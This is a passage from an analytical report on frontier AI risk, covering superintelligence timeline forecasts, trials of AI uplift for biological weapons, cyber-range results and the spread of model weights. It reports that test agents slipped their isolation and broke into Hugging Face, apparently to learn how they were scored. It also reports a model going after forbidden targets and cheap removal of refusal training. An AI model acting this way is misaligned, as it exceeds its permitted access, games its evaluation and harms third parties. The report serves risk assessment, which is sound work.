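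These failures are consistent with the doubled pace at Anthropic, because a company can go much faster if its researchers choose the direction and AI does the programming. But people still have to decide what to try and interpret the results, which limits the speed-up. For the loop to run without them, AI has to get much better at the kind of judgement METR found it weakest at.

### When superintelligence might arrive

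The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, lengthened its timelines around the turn of the year but has since returned to 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecasts much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

The two groups' forecasts differ partly because they are about different milestones. The AI Futures Project mainly forecasts when AI will take over AI research, a single occupation done on computers by people who are trying hard to automate it. The panel forecast when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That date depends on the last occupation in which AI reaches this level, so AI could surpass nearly all lawyers, programmers and scientists years earlier. The panel also assumed the milestone would arrive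 this century, which excludes later dates. Neither milestone is superintelligence, though the panel's is closer to it.

The panel answered the survey in April and May 2026, before AI solved a Millennium problem and METR published its assessment of Anthropic, so some members would probably give earlier dates now.

But definitions and timing can't explain a gap of more than 20 years. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 and the feedback loop then works as Cotra fears, superintelligence would arrive soon afterwards, and it could presumably learn the remaining office jobs long before 2050. Someone who believes both dates must think the loop is weak, perhaps because computing power limits it or because some occupations depend on experience that AI can't get quickly. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think the opposite. They find it plausible that further training could turn one of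 today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build smarter systems.

Past accuracy doesn't clearly favour either side. The panel's short-term forecasts have mostly been too low, while progress has been somewhat slower than *AI 2027* predicted. That suggests a date between their two forecasts, but the evidence is weak because neither side's predictions about whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration have been tested yet.

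The next year should provide a better test. If reinforcement learning gave Anthropic a one-time speedup, its capability index should keep rising at about 29 points a year, or more slowly. If AI is driving its own improvement, the rate should keep climbing, to 40 points a year and beyond. Outsiders can tell only if Anthropic keeps sharing scores for the models it doesn't release.

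## Testing whether AI brings biological weapons within reach

Amodei's argument depends on AI supplying practical skill that most people lack. Researchers can't test this fully, because that would mean letting volunteers build a weapon, but they can test part of it by giving people harmless tasks and comparing those who have AI with those who don't.

### A ladder of tests

The tests range from exams, which take days and can cover every new model, to laboratory trials, which take months but are much closer to real work.

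| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | A model answers expert-level questions by itself | Whether the model has the knowledge | Whether a person could get at that knowledge and use it |
| Questions for people with AI | Novices answer similar questions with a model's help | Whether untrained people can draw on what the model knows | Long projects, where small mistakes add up |
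| Written plans | People write a plan or a set of instructions, and experts grade it | Whether AI fills gaps in someone's planning | Whether the plan would work |
| Laboratory work | Novices carry out harmless procedures that resemble dangerous ones | Whether AI helps people get physical results | Obtaining materials, working in secret and using the weapon |

When people take part, researchers usually assign them at random to one of two groups. Both groups can use the internet, because much of the information is already public, but only one can also use AI. Graders then score the work without knowing which group it came from, since a grader who expected AI to help might mark its users generously. Researchers also tend to switch off the model's safeguards, because they can learn little about its ability if it refuses to answer.

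The hard part is recruiting enough people. Suppose a trial has 75 people in each group, and 4 succeed without AI and 6 with it. The success rate with AI is 1.5 times as high, but the counts are so small that chance could easily have produced the difference. Statisticians express this with a 95% interval:

- Uncertainty in the logarithm of the ratio: √(1/4 − 1/75 + 1/6 − 1/75) = 0.62
- Margin: e^(1.96 × 0.62) = about 3.4
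- Interval: from 1.5 ÷ 3.4 to 1.5 × 3.4, or about 0.4 to 5

The trial therefore can't rule out either no effect or a fivefold effect. The researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

### Questions that most virologists get wrong

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. It asks about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The full test has 279 questions, of which 172 require images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A question with five statements has 32 possible selections, so random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

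On a test of virology know-how, expert virologists scored about 22% and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. o3 beat 94% of the experts, even though they were answering questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by a researcher on a later laboratory trial. Sceptics had often said that textbooks don't contain this kind of know-how, so the result seriously weakened the view that models only repeat published material.

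A novice may still be unable to use the knowledge. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the details that matter. Someone whose experiment has failed has to notice the failure, work out which details are relevant, describe them, and recognise a bad answer.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Scale Labs and the biosecurity research group SecureBio tested whether AI helps novices with computer-based biology tasks that could be misused. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did programming tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the models did better alone than the novices did with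 their help, so the novices didn't get all the help the models could have given.

### Written plans

In 2024 the main studies of planning found little. Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack, with or without one of two chatbots. OpenAI gave biologists and students tasks from the stages of making a biological threat. Later trials found larger effects:

| Trial | Model | Participants | Result |
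|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Two unnamed chatbots | 36 experts, students and novices | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students; neither significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 people per group | Average score of 63% with AI and 25% without |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 33 biologists with doctorates | Average score of 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without |

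Better models probably explain much of the change, but not necessarily all of it. RAND's teams used public versions of the chatbots, which often refused to help, while OpenAI and Anthropic used versions with fewer safeguards. The tasks and grading also differed, so the results in the table aren't directly comparable.

In Anthropic's 2025 trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it. Each group had fewer than a dozen people, so this figure is imprecise. The trial influenced Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it did not say that the model had definitely crossed the threshold for requiring them. In the 2026 trial, even the best plans had flaws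 that kept the graders from judging them fully workable.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) graded written instructions on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant that something essential was missing, and then tried out a selection in a laboratory to confirm that the grades were meaningful. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with people using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

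The odds ratio of 4.7 exaggerates the difference if you read it as a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a 54% chance of success, so AI would make success 2.7 times as likely as the internet group's 20%. That is still a large effect, and the interval excludes the possibility that AI made no difference. However, following instructions takes more skill than obtaining them.

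### The laboratory trial

Few researchers have tested that skill directly. A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave staff with no laboratory experience a routine exercise with bacteria. About ten people took part, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

The research organisation Active Site ran a much larger trial in Massachusetts between June and August 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, who had almost no laboratory experience, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. The three core tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless one. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions,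 and had to work out which supplies they needed.

Half of the participants could use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other half had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks, and the team had registered it before the trial began.

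Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these completion rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI helped people finish, but its results are also compatible with AI more than doubling their chances. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

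Other measures were somewhat better for AI:

- On the task of growing cells and keeping them alive, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. This narrowly missed statistical significance, though the gap was significant among people who attended nearly every session.
- People with AI finished that task about six days earlier.
- The team divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
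- Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The team chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the measure they registered in advance. Still, nearly all the results point in the same direction, so it would be surprising if AI had been useless. But if AI had multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by five, the pooled estimate should have been much higher.

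In a survey accompanying the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them, although they had generally underestimated AI's performance in mathematics and programming.

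### Hands-on skill, materials and Aum Shinrikyo

Sceptics had predicted a result like this. Much laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Someone with perfect instructions can still ruin an experiment that depends on steady hands or on noticing that something looks slightly wrong. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued from the history of state programmes that teams hold this knowledge and easily lose it when they work badly together. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, a place to work and a way to avoid attention. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reported in September 2026 that quite a few scientists think existing precautions are enough.

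The sceptics' best-known example is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway. Before that attack, it spent several years trying to make biological weapons. It had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training, including a former graduate student in virology who led the biological work. It attempted several releases, but none is known to have killed anyone. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, and later analysis showed they were a harmless strain used in vaccines.

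The cult was rich and had trained staff, so its failure suggests that a lone novice with a chatbot is unlikely to succeed, but only if AI couldn't have fixed what went wrong. Some of the cult's mistakes were technical, and a good adviser might have caught them. Others came from secrecy, haste and a leader whom members were afraid to contradict, and better technical advice wouldn't have fixed those. This is also a single case from more than 30 years ago, when biology and its equipment were harder to use. The cult did kill people with chemicals, so its failures don't show that such a group is incapable of dangerous laboratory work.

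Those who worry more about AI reply that it can troubleshoot. Written instructions can't answer questions when an experiment goes wrong, but a model can look at a photograph and suggest what to try next. AISI found that the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts on written troubleshooting questions, and in mid-2025 models began to beat experts on questions that included images.

SecureBio's scientists also think that sceptics fail to distinguish easy skills from hard ones. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without. They estimate that learning to run a procedure reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills.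 Their estimates are based on their own laboratory experience, not an experiment. People also usually learn such skills around others who already have them.

Active Site's trial produced results that neither side of this dispute would have predicted. Growing cells was expected to depend on tacit knowledge more than any other task, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so video may convey a fair amount of what text can't. Many participants also failed at something that required no manual skill.

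Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the conversations and notebooks of people in the AI group. One task began with a computer exercise in which participants chose supplies from a list and a way to combine them. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) later succeeded, so clumsy laboratory work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered wrong items along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 12 of 29, or 41%.

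That 41% is probably too high for the whole group, since people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. But the models often gave wrong advice about the choice, so both AI's errors and their lack of practice held novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these errors and answer badly worded questions better.

The laboratory evidence supports the sceptics' view that AI did not help novices very much in mid-2025. It gives less support to their explanation that a lack of hands-on skill was the problem. Skill alone can't explain the results, because some of the failures came from mistakes that newer models don't make. It is unclear how many more people would finish with a current model, because even with correct advice they would still have to do the laboratory work, and at least 17 of the 29 failed at that stage.

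### The models of late 2026

SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Experts scored 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra also did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on a test about human pathogens but worse on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no sudden jump in biological ability.

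The best score on the virology test has risen from about 44% to about 61% since early 2025, though SecureBio has revised the questions during that time. Scores on FrontierMath, whose answers a program can check, rose much faster over roughly the same period. But percentages on different tests aren't really comparable, and some virology questions may have disputed answers that keep any model from reaching 100%.

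OpenAI's risk ratings have changed less than its models. It first gave a product its "High" rating for biology and chemistry in July 2025, in the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. Most forecasters had thought such a rating unlikely. The rating is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and OpenAI applied it as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could do so. Both GPT-6.2 models have the same rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The only higher level is "Critical", so "High" can cover a wide range of ability.

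*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run a simulated laboratory project by itself. The project involved harmless organisms and several weeks' worth of work. The model designed the experiment, operated the instruments and had to recover from its own mistakes. OpenAI said it didn't yet know what result should cause concern. If AI could run a real automated laboratory, the user's lack of manual skill would matter much less, but the simulation assumed an advanced, well-funded facility, which few criminals have.

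For the other test, OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to see whether a version of the model without safeguards would come up with new biological threats when given only vague, open-ended requests. They concluded that it was weak at this and struggled to combine known ideas creatively. This result is more relevant to superintelligence than any exam score, because the greatest fear about such a system is that it could find dangers no expert has thought of. But the test involved only two experts and one style of request, so it doesn't show what the model would do for someone more persistent.

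AI may also help people use specialist biological software, which normally takes training. Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven models for RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026). Many chose a suitable program about 80% of the time when the question described a function, but all did worse when it described a realistic project. They could operate two of the programs, but not reliably, and often failed because they mishandled data. Some developers keep such software private to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can recreate it from published descriptions, and SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra's copies sometimes outperformed the originals.

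### Why the trials lag behind

Nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models. AISI has run its own laboratory studies but hasn't published most of the results. It says that novices can succeed at hard tasks when they have AI, and that heavier users are more likely to succeed. Those users may have been more motivated, and Hong and colleagues found no link between AI use and success at growing cells.

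The delay comes mostly from the work a trial requires. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. For its trial, Active Site had to recruit 153 people, equip a laboratory, supervise them for eight weeks, assess their samples blind and analyse the results. It also asked biosecurity and national security experts whether publication was safe. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released better models. A trial that began today would probably also be out of date by the time it was published.

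Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Someone with a biology degree and a year in a laboratory already has the manual skills, asks better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. AI might improve such a person's performance by a smaller percentage but still bring them closer to a weapon. Anthropic's planning trial with trained biologists found a clear benefit from AI, and *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported work on biological weapons. The cases don't show that any of the scientists meant harm.

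A laboratory trial of trained people using current models would show more about the risk than another trial with novices. But it would be harder to justify, because the participants would finish with more of the skills that worry researchers, and a detailed account of where AI helped them would be useful to an attacker.

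## Testing whether AI makes serious cyberattacks easier

Cyber tests can cover a whole attack, whereas biology trials have to stop well short of a weapon. Researchers build a computer network, let a model break into it and then wipe the machines. They can easily repeat the attack many times. These tests therefore give much better evidence of a model's ability than biology trials do. Researchers also have more evidence of real harm to compare the results with, because cyberattacks happen every day.

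### From puzzles to whole networks

The simplest tests are hacking puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. Researchers hide a piece of text in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model has to find the weakness and retrieve the text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner puzzles. No model completed an expert-level puzzle before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

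Each puzzle tests one skill. A real break-in can take dozens of steps across many machines, and the intruder has to work out each next step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets through each one 95% of the time. Its chance of completing them all is 0.95^32, or about 19%. If it improved to 99% per step, its puzzle score would rise by only four points, but its chance of completing the attack would rise to about 72%. Real attackers can retry failed steps, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a model that has barely improved on puzzles can suddenly start completing attacks.

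For this reason AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish.

AISI's own estimates of the pace have been too low. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months at an 80% success rate, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that newer models had since exceeded the earlier projections.

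### AISI's results from April to December 2026

AISI's first simulated company network, called The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, vulnerable networks once someone had given it access to them.

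OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview did better and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system.

On 1 December AISI published results for its hardest network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. AISI had spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for a model to find.

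| Test network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 completed runs |

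Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 75%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

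The models received a goal but no instructions for reaching it. AISI says they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. By contrast, the same model was weak at inventing biological threats. One likely reason for the difference is that an attack on a computer gives immediate feedback on whether it has worked, much as a computer can check a proof.

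### How far the Zero Energy result carries over

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- Automatic protection software was running, but no person or AI was responding to signs of an intrusion.
- A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
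- One of the standard protections in Windows was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates.

I expect the lack of responders to matter most, because the median run took more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team a lot of time to notice an intruder and cut off its access. But many organisations have nobody watching at night, so the test may be closer to their situation than to a bank's. The setup error is harder to weigh because it let the models skip the first stage of the attack, and we can't tell from these runs how often they would have got through it.

 

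Other differences favour the attacker. Zero Energy was a small, tidy network with no real users, while real networks have forgotten old machines and staff who fall for fraudulent emails. AISI also noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could improve the results.

AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which matters most for misuse. This probably depends on the attacker's skill. A novice could not break into a hardened network alone, so a model that can do so when given a goal would supply nearly all of the ability. Skilled hackers can already break into some such networks, so a model would mainly let them attack more targets for less money. Neither could buy what AISI tested, though, because AISI spent the $168 on a model without its safeguards.

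### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating means

Under the Preparedness Framework, the policy behind OpenAI's risk ratings, a model reaches "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

- Find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them
- Devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal

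On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. Earlier models had reached only High. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold.

The evidence between those dates came from benchmarks and expert testing. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. Experts then had Astra examine a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

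This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws. It is weaker evidence that Astra can do so in "many" systems, since a browser and an operating system are only two kinds, though huge numbers of people use them. OpenAI had to judge whether that was enough. The Zero Energy result came later and bears more directly on the second condition. AISI said the result supported the rating for both Astra models, but nobody was defending the network, so it was an incomplete test of a "hardened target".

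Another outside evaluation found clear limits. The security company Irregular tested models on real software and hardware, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Despite its perfect record on one network, GPT-6 Astra failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the elite ones, though it did far better than its predecessor. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human difficulty ratings don't reliably predict how well models will do. On a separate set of full attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

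### Attacks on record

Anthropic published the best-known early case in November 2025. It said that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a handful of important decisions in each operation. Anthropic didn't say whether that share measured time, but if it did, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations.

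Security researchers raised doubts about Anthropic's account, partly because the company had not published the technical traces that other companies would need to check it or look for the same intruders. Anthropic also had to correct its original claim that the attack made thousands of requests per second. Yann LeCun accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-weight models. On the other hand, Anthropic admitted that its own product had helped spies and that Claude had sometimes invented results, which makes the report less likely to be marketing. The campaign probably happened much as described, but nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed its estimate of 80% to 90%.

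On 19 November 2026, the European Commission confirmed an "AI-generated cyber campaign" that it had detected on 22 October. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) noted that the European Union had never before reported an attack that used an AI tool. The incident reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission had itself taken some services offline as a precaution. Investigators had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

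The attackers reportedly used a free hacking tool that the FBI had warned about a week earlier because criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that these attackers were combining such tools with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. The tools worked quickly and without stopping, but they were easy to detect and exploited only familiar weaknesses. The NCSC thought good basic security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

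So the attacks on record look much more like The Last Ones than Zero Energy. The AI looks for mistakes that a careful organisation would already have fixed, and does so faster and more thoroughly than a person would. That is still serious, because many organisations leave such mistakes unfixed.

Financial losses would be the most useful measure of harm, but full figures for 2026 are not available yet, since the FBI normally publishes its yearly total the following spring. That total will also be a poor measure of AI-run break-ins, which could double without visibly changing it. Most of the $16.6 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI for 2024 came from fraud. Ransomware accounted for only about $12 million, partly because the FBI's ransomware figure leaves out lost business and repairs.

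People can also easily blame AI for harm it didn't cause. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. AI may have contributed indirectly to the National Security Agency's outage, which the US director of national intelligence attributed to hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found.

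### Counting software flaws

Security researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic, a French technology site, reported that the security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, which sounds reassuring until you work out the numbers:

- 2025: at most 50,000 flaws × 1.4% = up to 700 exploited
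- 2026, to mid-November: 100,000 flaws × 1.4% = about 1,400 exploited

Attackers exploited about twice as many flaws, because the total doubled and the share exploited stayed the same. At the same pace, the full year would bring about 114,000 flaws, about 1,600 of them exploited. The true number exploited in 2026 may be even higher, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws that researchers recorded in the autumn, and victims have had little time to notice attacks.

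However, twice as many exploited flaws doesn't mean twice as much harm, because a flaw counts as exploited whether attackers used it against one victim or 10,000. A higher total also doesn't mean that software has become worse. Most of these flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and everyone is safer when defenders find and fix one.

British officials nevertheless said in early November that they had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This seems to conflict with VulnCheck's steady share, but the officials and VulnCheck may be counting different things, since attackers can use twice as many flaws without breaking into twice as many organisations. The officials' statement also fits with the NCSC's later report of more AI-assisted attacks if some attackers had switched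 to AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, without any malicious person directing them. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability and had supposedly isolated them from one another. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

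By the definitions used here, this was loss of control, not misuse. It is still relevant to misuse because it shows that AI can break into a real company and not just a simulated one. OpenAI says Astra, the model that later beat Zero Energy, was not involved, so the attack didn't require it. But the attack did involve hundreds of agents without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products, and few criminals could assemble such a group. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

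The agents' behaviour was not a complete fluke. OpenAI later gave GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks in a simulation, with tempting but forbidden targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, the model tried to reach them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Other developers have had milder incidents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means.

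In response to the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security. In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A break-in by an AI harms the victim about as much whether the AI's owner is malicious or careless.

### Why harm has lagged behind ability

Models can now break into a hardened test network for less than $200, but most recorded attacks exploit old mistakes. This gap has several possible explanations, with different implications for what happens next.

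Limited access probably explains a good deal. The most capable models refuse most requests for help with attacks, and OpenAI reserves Astra's advanced hacking abilities for a small group of approved users. The NCSC describes attackers using cheap open models, which suggests that they have weaker systems. If limited access is the main reason, harm should rise when models of Astra's level become available without safeguards.

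Faster patching may also have helped, since defenders have been using AI to find flaws before attackers do. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer of 2026. Patches can't protect organisations that don't install them, however. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

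Attackers may also have little need for better tools. A criminal gang living well off stolen passwords gains nothing from original security research. It also has to choose victims, negotiate and launder the money, so if breaking in takes 20% of its time and AI reduces that to nothing, it can handle only 25% more victims. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. States or terrorist groups that want to cause as much damage as possible would have more use for the new abilities, but they are far rarer than criminal gangs.

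Delay may explain some of the gap. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only in September, and organisations take time to discover and disclose attacks. The European Commission publicly confirmed its incident after four weeks, when the news site Politico had already reported it, and spies try to stay hidden for much longer than that.

Poor detection is the most worrying possibility because the harm would already have happened. Victims can often tell that someone broke in, but not whether AI carried out the attack. The attacks that the NCSC attributes to AI come from tools that are easy to detect, so its count is biased towards clumsy attacks. A quiet attack by a much better model might look like the work of a skilled human team, or go unnoticed.

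The evidence so far best fits two explanations, limited access and attackers' habits. Either would lead to what the NCSC describes, which is more attacks that use weaker models against familiar weaknesses. The evidence doesn't rule out hidden attacks, because it would look the same if they were happening. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, has warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. He gave no number, but the agency's count of serious incidents for 2027 should show whether he was right.

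## Judging how fast dangerous capabilities spread

If limited access keeps criminals from using the strongest hacking models, that protection lasts only until they can get something comparable. An ability can spread beyond the company that first developed it in four ways. A developer can publish a model's weights. A rival can train its own model on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. A thief can copy the weights or the training methods. Or another developer can reach the same ability through its own research, which gets easier as costs fall.

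### What a download provides

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its full ability and can keep the model indefinitely. Refusal training is cheap to undo. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Computing power is a weaker limit than the size of these models suggests. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. An Nvidia B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least five. A server with eight B300s costs several hundred thousand dollars, but anyone can rent one by the hour. Running costs are low. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus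 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

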